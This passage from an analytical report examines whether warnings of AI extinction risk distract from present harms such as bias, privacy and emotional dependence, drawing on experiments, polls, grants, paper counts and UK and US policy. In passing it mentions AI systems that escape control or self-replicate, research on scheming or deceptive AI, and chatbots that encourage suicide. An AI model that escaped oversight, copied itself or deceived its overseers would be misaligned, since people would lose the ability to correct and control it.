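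The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but not that it was less capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 1, the rating for immediate harm also rose, as one would expect if worry spreads between related threats. In Study 3, this effect was smaller and no longer significant after the adjustment.

One result favours the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but a value of 0.049 would be only trivially stronger evidence. If Study 2 were the only experiment, a critic could fairly cite it as evidence that reading about existential risk makes immediate problems, such as biased hiring software, seem less serious.

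Study 3 had more participants and found a small, non-significant rise instead. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of up to 0.2 is possible, but one of 0.42 is unlikely. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The participants in Study 3 were American and rated every statement. Either difference, or chance, might explain the conflicting results. Overall, the evidence suggests that any effect on individual concern is small.

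### Ratings, rankings and budgets

In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Mowshowitz took these experiments to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her claim fits the data better, because the experiments measured a narrow kind of concern.

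Participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same session. By then the extinction statement was at least eight months old, so many people in the control group had presumably heard such warnings already. The experiments therefore measured the effect of seeing a few more headlines after the warnings of spring 2023. They can't show the effect of months of repeated coverage, or what would have happened if nobody had issued the warnings.

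The questionnaire also drew participants' attention to bias, which someone absorbed by news about extinction might otherwise not think about. And participants can give every danger ten out of ten on a rating scale, whereas editors and funders have to divide limited space and money between topics.

A ranking would force people to choose between problems, because moving extinction from fifth place to second pushes three others down by one. Hoes and Gilardi included a ranking by impact in the first two studies and a ranking by likelihood in the second. They also included a petition and questions about support for AI policies. But the main text of their article gives results only for the ratings.

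Researchers could learn more by asking each participant to divide $100 among several causes. The list should include causes unrelated to AI, such as hospitals and roads, because otherwise any extra money for preventing extinction would have to come from other AI dangers, such as bias or loss of privacy. Suppose the control group gives $10 to preventing extinction, $30 to AI's present harms and $60 to hospitals and roads (these figures are invented). If people who have read the warnings give $25, $30 and $45, the extra $15 for preventing extinction has come from hospitals and roads. If they give $25, $15 and $60, it has come from present harms, as the critics would predict. Researchers could set the same task for grant officers or legislators' staff, whose choices have more effect on what gets done.

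### Longer arguments

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, taken as people arrived and again after about an hour of argument on AI extinction risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

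About 180 people attended the talk, and 89 of them answered surveys both before and after it. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from between 40 and 60 per cent before the talk to between 60 and 80 per cent afterwards. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Twenty-nine raised their estimate and six lowered it.

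Estimates changed most among newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed with the extinction statement, so overall agreement could not rise much, but the proportion who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

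The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and some may have given the answers they thought were expected. There was also no control group. The surveys can't show whether the talk distracted people from present harms, because Kestin and Soares didn't ask about those harms. Asking about bias or privacy before and after the talk would have roughly tested the critics' claim.

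Experts were just as hard to move in a reading test. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning and received 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an excerpt on the difficulty of controlling AI by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher;
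- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies;
- part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future;
- an article from *Wired* about preventing misuse of AI, which doesn't mention extinction and served as the baseline.

Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field found a slight shift towards concern, too small to distinguish from chance. Field thinks experts hold two firm worldviews, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. That may be so, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

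None of the nine statements was about bias, privacy or false answers, so neither Field nor Kestin and Soares can say whether a longer or better argument about extinction would reduce concern about companies that use AI unethically. One participant did raise the distraction argument unprompted. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, this person answered that the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Both sets of results suggest that the audience matters. A legislator new to the argument might respond like the newcomers at Harvard, while one who has heard it for years might barely respond.

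### Which warnings move people to act

Some people who fear extinction think campaigners should emphasise other harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that threats to jobs and children move the public more, and that the resulting pressure could produce rules that also guard against catastrophe. Safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm would help against both a chatbot that encourages suicide and a system that escapes control. The four work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, so they have a professional interest in how to campaign. They admit that the plan could stall at superficial measures such as age limits for chatbots.

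An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which were most and least likely to make the participant act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

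This method has the opposite weakness to a rating scale. People must pick a worst message every time, so a message can finish last and still persuade many people. Trippenbach and colleagues also asked what would make people act but didn't check whether anyone did. Nobody read about extinction before deciding whether to act on jobs, so the test can't show that one warning weakens another.

Some concrete harms, such as mental health and inequality, also did poorly, while the more distant threat of weapons of mass destruction did better than either. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the mental health score, which was otherwise average. The six themes didn't include bias, privacy or false answers, so the test doesn't show whether the harms critics mention most often would mobilise people better than extinction.

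Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction warnings performed poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three come from older research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

A British trial in March 2026 had a stronger design. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Since the top score was exactly 100, the index probably measures each harm against the others. If so, a score of 14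 doesn't mean that reading about extinction had almost no effect.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines all the groups. A breakdown by group would be valuable because the Lab set out to measure actions as well as intentions. Its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who say they are worried about AI and the few who do anything about it.

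The entrepreneur adds that a London protest about extinction in February 2026 drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak because signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a march. The post also gives a counterexample. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used warnings of catastrophe to win public support for AI safety measures from more than 100 British parliamentarians. A message that has little effect on the public may still persuade the people who set the legislative agenda, whom the critics were most worried about.

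An experiment on AI and jobs shows how far intentions can differ from actions. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and a control group read none. About 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but about 3 per cent did so when they reached the link at the end of the survey.

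The pessimistic statement warned about jobs, the theme that did best in the American message test. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64 per cent in the control group, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of the petitions. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about three percentage points. Support for regulation rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, though the evidence for this was borderline. Simply raising the subject of AI may make some people want rules for it.

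Unlike Hoes and Gilardi, Battiston and colleagues did a follow-up survey. About two months after the first survey, they questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. These people had to read three paragraphs and answer questions about them correctly before they could continue, so reading five headlines probably doesn't have a lasting effect either. Repeated coverage might, but so far no experiment has tested this for warnings about extinction.

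Campaigners have also found that present harms can make distant ones easier to believe. The consultancy Engagious found in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) that it needed a real example of harm, the Hugging Face break-in, to make catastrophic risk plausible to participants. They responded by naming *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films and programmes, perhaps because the script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. After hearing about both present problems and future risks, conservatives were grudgingly willing to accept government regulation. Because they heard about the two together, Engagious could not separate their effects.

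## Searches, polls, grants and papers: attention measured over time

Records that span months of warnings are more relevant to the critics' complaint than short experiments, but they are harder to interpret. In December 2023 Erich Grunewald compiled several such records in a blog post that Swoboda and colleagues later relied on. He complained that both sides confidently asserted their views and that nobody seemed to have looked at the evidence.

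Grunewald worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the AI safety camp than to people focused on present harms. He examined new policies such as President Biden's executive order, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. He called each piece of evidence weak on its own, but thought that together they gave some reason to believe that attention to existential risk had not so far reduced attention or money for present harms.

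### Google searches

Grunewald checked searches for 14 subjects, people and organisations connected with present or near-term harms. Searches for 11 of them were higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. But people had become more interested in AI generally, which could explain the rise whatever the warnings did. So Grunewald used a causal model with three quantities: interest in AI generally (A), interest in existential risk (X) and interest in the topic in question (Y). In its simplest form the model is:

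X = a·A + u

Y = b·X + c·A + v

He wanted to estimate b, the change in interest in a topic when interest in existential risk rises and general interest in AI stays the same. The terms u and v stand for everything else that influences searches. The estimate is right only if u and v are unrelated, meaning that nothing apart from general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, and if interest in the topic never causes interest in existential risk.

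The table gives some of his results in standard deviations, which measure how much a series usually varies. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a value from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
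| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to +0.29 | +0.9 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to +0.37 | +0.1 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

For ten of the 14 topics, the interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with a small gain, a small loss or no effect. There were clear losses for copyright and AI ethics, and clear gains for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. Grunewald named copyright as the only possible exception to his conclusion, and discounted it because the word covers far more than AI. AI ethics is also an exception by his own figures, although a very small one.

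Searches for copyright rose a lot overall, but by the model's estimate they would have risen more without the interest in existential risk. Other things, such as artists' complaints about image generators, could have raised them by more than that interest lowered them. If the model is right, a critic could fairly call the lowering effect displacement.

There is good reason to doubt that it is. Grunewald tested the model on people who warn about AI, since talk of extinction should lead the public to look them up. The results were +0.3 for Stuart Russell, +0.2 for Max Tegmark, +0.1 each for Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and −0.1 for the researcher Paul Christiano. Bender's +0.4 is higher than any of these. Perhaps journalists writing about extinction quoted her so often that readers became curious. Or perhaps the same events led people to search for both her and existential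 risk, which the model's assumptions rule out.

Such hidden common causes could bias the results in either direction. A televised hearing that covered both extinction and biased software would send viewers to look up both. Talk of extinction would then appear to raise interest in bias, which could hide a real loss. The school year could instead make talk of extinction appear to reduce interest in ethics. If students search for "AI ethics" when they have essays to write, those searches drop in June, just after the extinction statement appeared, even if the statement distracted no one. A lawsuit over a pop song could raise searches for copyright in a week when extinction happened to be in the news, or in a week when it wasn't. Causation could also run backwards, if people read Gebru and Bender's reply to the pause letter and then looked up the letter.

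Grunewald accepted that his model probably left out such causes and called the result weak evidence. The result still makes a large, immediate collapse of interest in present harms unlikely, but it can't rule out a slow decline, because the model as he describes it has no delay between a warning and its effect.

### Followers and grants

Critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, each gained followers suddenly around that time or soon after. The quarrel made its participants better known, which fits the search results. But a person can follow Bender for the argument about extinction without reading anything about wage theft.

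Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. All three received new grants in 2023, and he concluded that they had no more trouble raising money than before. Some of the grants lasted five years and others two, so comparing their value per year is fairer.

| Recipient | Grants made in 2021, per year | Grants made in 2023, per year |
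|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $693,000 |
| AI for the People | $400,000 | $175,000 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $833,000 | $550,000 |
| Total | $1.35 million | $1.42 million |

Grunewald gave no length for one 2021 grant, Ford's $300,000 to AI for the People, which appears in the table as a single year's money. On that basis, the total hardly changed, and two of the three organisations received less per year. His list may also be incomplete. The grants therefore support his view less strongly than he suggested, though they are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding. He also cited a promise by ten American foundations, on 1 November 2023, to spend more than $200 million on present harms. That would far exceed everything in the table, but the foundations didn't say over how many years they would spend it.

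Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have started considering some of the 2023 grants before the pause letter. Renewals would be a better test. Ford's 2023 grant to Gebru's institute was for two years and its grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was for three, so they came up for renewal in 2025 and 2026.

Nobody seems to have published totals for 2024 to 2026 that count grants for AI safety and grants for present harms by the same rules. Comparing the two totals would be misleading if one included companies' spending on their own researchers and the other included only charity. A grant to study manipulative chatbots could also count toward either total. Even totals counted by the same rules wouldn't prove that safety grants displace grants for present harms, since a donor who pays for work on extinction risk might otherwise have paid for vaccines.

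Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism has the same difficulty. Defenders of the warnings sometimes point out that nobody accuses climate change of distracting from overfishing, but Grunewald thought it might distract from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and arguably gets too little attention. Air pollution's share of deaths has fallen over three decades, but it might have fallen faster if environmentalists had cared less about the climate. He concluded that the argument about distraction mattered little, since people who agreed about the size of the risks would have nothing left to argue about. That goes too far, because people who agree on the risks can still disagree about where more money would do the most good.

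### What the polls tracked

Polls are a better guide to worry than searches, but comparable long-run opinion data on AI is rare, according to the research publication Our World in Data.

In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and it has repeated the question since. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

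| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | – | 37% |
| December 2022 | – | 38% |
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| August 2023 | – | 52% |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| August 2024 | – | 51% |
| Late 2024 | 36% | – |
| June 2025 | – | 50% |
| June 2026 | – | 52% |

Concern about AI in daily life rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the following summer, a period that included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. It has barely changed since. Fear of extinction was slightly lower when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults in November, and MarketingProfs, a marketing news site, reported that it had dropped to 36 per cent a year later. These trends don't fit the idea that the two worries compete, which would have held down concern about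 everyday AI in spring 2023 and raised it as fear of extinction faded. This is only a loose test, because people afraid of extinction may also tell Pew that they are concerned about AI in daily life.

YouGov found that more Americans feared the end of the human race later in 2025 than in March of that year. More also expected AI to be bad for society, and slightly more were very concerned about particular effects, but fewer expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. According to TechSpot (2026), the share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in general over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026.

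Fear of extinction has also become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. This split could help test the idea of a finite pool of worry. If the pool is finite, liberals' worry about bias and privacy should have fallen relative to conservatives' over the same three years.

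YouGov (2023), which had asked the question for six years, recorded a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival. Respondents choose among threats to humanity, so fear of AI may have crowded out fear of other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or climate change, rather than concern about biased software.

These questions all measure worry rather than priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters for the magazine The Argument. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. If so few voters make AI a priority, fear of extinction can't be displacing many other concerns. The poll dates from early June 2026, before the summer's break-outs and Coxon's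 resignation.

After the resignation, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This figure is not directly comparable with YouGov's 36 per cent, because Quinnipiac asked about a "potential threat" and YouGov about AI actually ending the human race. Even so, according to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, people were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm.

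People haven't stopped worrying about present harms either. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy, compared with 41 per cent about the end of the human race. A single poll can't show whether worry about privacy was higher before. None of the series above separately measures attention to false answers or emotional dependence.

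Local politicians are closer to the people the critics had in mind. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. They asked both groups the same questions about what AI would do between 2025 and 2050. Across the two surveys, 83 per cent expected more surveillance, 69 per cent more misinformation and 64 per cent weaker data security. None of these expectations changed significantly between 2022 and 2023.

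Support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Support for particular measures, such as stricter privacy rules and checks for bias in hiring software, stayed about the same. Four-fifths of the officials already wanted stricter privacy rules, which left little room for a rise. That weakens a possible criticism, that an opportunity was missed when the officials became much keener on regulation in general but not on rules for present harms.

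The survey could also have missed moderate changes. To keep it short, Hatz and colleagues showed each official only five of the 15 policy questions, so about 170 people answered each one in each year. They surveyed different officials the second time, so they couldn't see who had changed their mind. Given those limits, the results show no sign that local officials stopped worrying about surveillance or misinformation during the months when warnings of extinction were most prominent.

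### Two research communities

Before ChatGPT, researchers usually argued about distraction in terms of "near-term" problems, such as privacy, biased algorithms and self-driving car crashes, and "long-term" problems, which mostly concerned machines at least as intelligent as humans. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, described hostility between the researchers working on each. Some who worked on near-term problems called the long-term ones overblown and a distraction, while some who worked on long-term problems thought these were far more important than anything else.

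Prunkl, who later worked with Swoboda on the distraction argument, and Whittlestone thought the two labels mixed up four separate choices:

- whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future;
- how much uncertainty to accept;
- whether to give priority to the most extreme outcomes.

They warned that a simple division into two camps could lead researchers to neglect whatever falls between them, such as the slow effects of existing systems on privacy or inequality. Emotional dependence on chatbots fits that description, because it comes from systems already in use but its effects may take years to appear.

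The camps are now called AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the gap between them. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove papers on other subjects. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

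They then looked at who had written papers together, among authors with at least two papers in the collection, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. That figure makes the gap look wider than it is, because it seems to leave out everyone who has worked on both subjects, and they make up 51 per cent of the authors. If the calculation excludes them, the result exactly matches the separate figures for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent).

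Another of Roytburg and Miller's measures also suggests a milder divide. They counted how often a chain of up to five collaborations connects two researchers. Such a chain connects 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one ethics researcher and one safety researcher, fewer than the 21.5 per cent they would expect by chance, but only 15.0 per cent of pairs in which both people work on ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

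The two camps also spend little time attacking each other in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model assess how each of some 3,500 papers dealt with the other field. The model classified 95.4 per cent as "disengagement" and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation". Ethics papers were more prone to confrontation. A paper can fall under "disengagement" simply because of its topic. One about biased mortgage software, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence.

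### Did ethics papers fall as safety papers rose?

Separation between two research groups doesn't show that one is displacing the other. Groups that never write together can still compete for the same jobs and conference places, or both can grow. Yearly counts are more useful, and *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides them for 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract. Silva defined safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller did, as work on highly capable systems that might pursue the wrong goals, escape control or help people cause a catastrophe.

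| Papers accepted | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 | 4.1 times |
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |

Ethics papers grew faster than the conferences as a whole, and their share stayed between about 5 and 7 per cent. Safety papers grew from almost none, with the sharpest rise from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, and overtook ethics papers in 2025.

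Silva, a critic of AI safety, argues that it has overshadowed ethics, and the counts support this as a claim about relative standing. Ten years ago a student who wanted to make AI less harmful would probably have read about fairness first, and that is no longer obvious. But the counts are weak evidence that safety displaced ethics. If ethics had reached 7 per cent of papers in 2025, the top of its range, it would have had about 1,410 papers instead of 1,213. Even if the growth of safety caused that entire shortfall, ethics lost only about 200 papers, while safety gained nearly 1,250. Most of the new safety papers must have come from somewhere else, such as researchers who would otherwise have worked on making models more capable.

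The critics could answer that 7 per cent is too low a benchmark. Chatbots spread to hundreds of millions of people in these years, and a count of published papers cannot rule out that ethics would have taken a much larger share if safety had not risen.

The evidence for displacement is somewhat better at the general conferences on machine learning and language, where most AI researchers publish. Ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 per cent of the total there by 2025, compared with 6.4 per cent for safety. But ethics papers averaged about 4.2 per cent over the whole six years, so their share had fallen from a peak to its usual level. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on fairness and bias, shows a similar levelling-off, with 53 papers in 2021, 145 in 2023, 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Growth slowed just when safety research increased sharply, which is consistent with displacement,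 but growth also slows after a field's first rush of interest in a new technology.

The ethics figures are more reliable than the safety ones. Silva's labels matched Roytburg and Miller's for 81 per cent of the papers the pair had called ethics, but for only 27 per cent of those they had called safety. Much of the rest of the safety group was work on making ordinary systems reliable. Researchers were already doing plenty of that in 2020, so counts based on a broader definition of safety would start higher and grow more slowly.

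The safety papers are also not all about extinction. Nearly three-quarters of those in Silva's count are about understanding what goes on inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 deal mainly with AI systems that scheme or deceive, keeping untrusted systems under control, testing for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. A method for stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions may protect its users now, regardless of its inventors' longer-term fears.

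Only 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts. None of the safety abstracts mentions Black communities. Silva also found papers showing that filters for toxic language, and some training meant to make models safer, work badly for speakers of African American English. This complaint is more direct than the one about distraction, because the safety measures themselves cause the harm.

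Silva's 20 categories of ethics research include fairness, privacy, copyright, misinformation and labour, but there is no category for over-reliance or emotional dependence. Fairness and privacy account for 65 per cent of the ethics papers. The growth of ethics research is therefore a poor measure of how much attention researchers paid to people who trusted a chatbot too much or became attached to one.

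## What governments did: summits, institutes and laws

The critics' best evidence that fear of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms comes from Britain. On 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak's government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

### Bletchley Park

On the first day, delegates met in eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what companies, governments and scientists should do about them. The table summarizes the chairs' notes on the four risk roundtables, from the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

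| Roundtable | Main conclusions |
|---|---|
| Misuse | GPT-4 and similar models make it slightly easier for unskilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. |
| Unpredictable advances | New models will very likely keep surprising their makers, and nobody can withdraw an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous. |
| Loss of control | Current models pose no existential risk, but there is too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. |
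| Effects on society | AI threatens democracy, rights and fairness, and governments should clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply. |

Three of the four roundtables dealt with dangers that people connect with extinction. Only one was about machines escaping human control, and the one on misuse was about human attackers. Science-fiction subjects took up between a quarter and three-quarters of the programme on risk, depending on how strictly one counts. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who chaired the roundtable on society, used the language of extinction for present harms, describing them in her summary as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

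Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, also wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the summit and Sunak's public conversation with Elon Musk at the end of it had moved long-term risks to the front of the safety debate. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, told MPs on a parliamentary committee that the organisers regarded bias, misinformation and interference in elections as "dimensions of safety" too.

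More than 100 organisations and individuals had protested two days before the summit, in an open letter to Sunak. The campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group organised the letter with the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes much of it. The signatories called the summit a closed event that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, while the companies that built the systems tried to shape the rules. They wanted governments to deal with software that fires workers, lenders that profile people by postcode, biometric surveillance, and discredited methods of predicting crime, but gave no example of a person harmed by using a chatbot.

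The letter was right that the organisers had left out trade unions. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees includes 46 academic and civil-society bodies and 40 companies and related organisations, but no union. The letter was less fair about the industry's critics. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla signed it and attended the summit, and the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute were also on the list.

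The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public published before the summit, names misuse and loss of control as the two main concerns and adds that "this is not to minimise the wider societal risks". The government thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were better left to each country's own policies and to international work already under way, for instance at the OECD. Swoboda and colleagues find this unremarkable, since climate summits also give priority to global warming over habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison suits chatbots less well than police software, because a national parliament can regulate police software by itself, while one company may sell the same chatbot in a hundred countries.

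The explanation also depends on how good the other processes were. Britain's own was a March 2023 white paper that proposed no new law and asked existing regulators to apply five general principles. It gave no new rights to workers dismissed by software. The summit produced no law on loss of control either, only a joint declaration and an occasion to launch a research institute without regulatory powers. The government still treated the two kinds of danger unequally, since it gave one of them an international meeting and a new institution. But this displaced work on present harms only if Sunak would otherwise have spent the effort on them, and it seems unlikely that he would have invited 27 other governments to Bletchley Park to discuss postcodes and loans.

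### From safety to security

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the new institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in 2023. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge, acknowledged that some risks were already harming people and that the existence of others was disputed. She then quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

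The rest of the paper is less one-sided than that line. It sets four priorities for testing models: abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Under effects on society, the department listed psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased answers and discrimination. It also noted that chatbots had already encouraged people to do harmful things. From the beginning, then, the institute had a mandate to study most harms to users, but it could not order companies to address them.

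On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Neither remark fits well with the founding paper, in which Sunak's government had twice promised work on bias. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications.

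The UK institute is a clear case of a present harm, bias, losing its place on an official agenda. But crime and national security replaced it, and the announcement didn't mention loss of control. Some of the crimes, such as using AI to make images of child abuse, were also present harms. The AI Now Institute had long worked on bias, but its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the UK institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory and warned that advanced models have security weaknesses of their own.

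Harms to users remained more of a priority than bias after the change. The AI Security Institute has since listed emotional dependence among four priorities for research on how society can withstand AI. The institute was created largely because of fears about future systems, but two years later it was collecting evidence on people's attachment to existing ones. It surveyed 2,028 people about using AI for companionship and emotional support. It also studied an online forum for users of the companion app Character.AI and found that negative posts rose sharply whenever the service went down. Some users described symptoms of withdrawal.

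### Washington

On the day the British campaigners published their letter, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that is much harder to fit into the critics' account. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) sets out eight principles. Four concern workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The others cover safety and security, innovation and competition, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. The principle on consumers promises safeguards for people who buy or use AI products, and names health care, financial services, education, housing, law and transport as fields where mistakes could be especially harmful.

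A critic could give the order's binding duties more weight than its principles. Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report to the government on their most powerful models. Until officials set a better threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of safety tests. The tests were to cover help with biological weapons, attacks on software, influence over real events, and the model's potential to copy itself. To protect consumers and victims of discrimination, by contrast, the order relied heavily on existing law and told federal agencies to enforce it.

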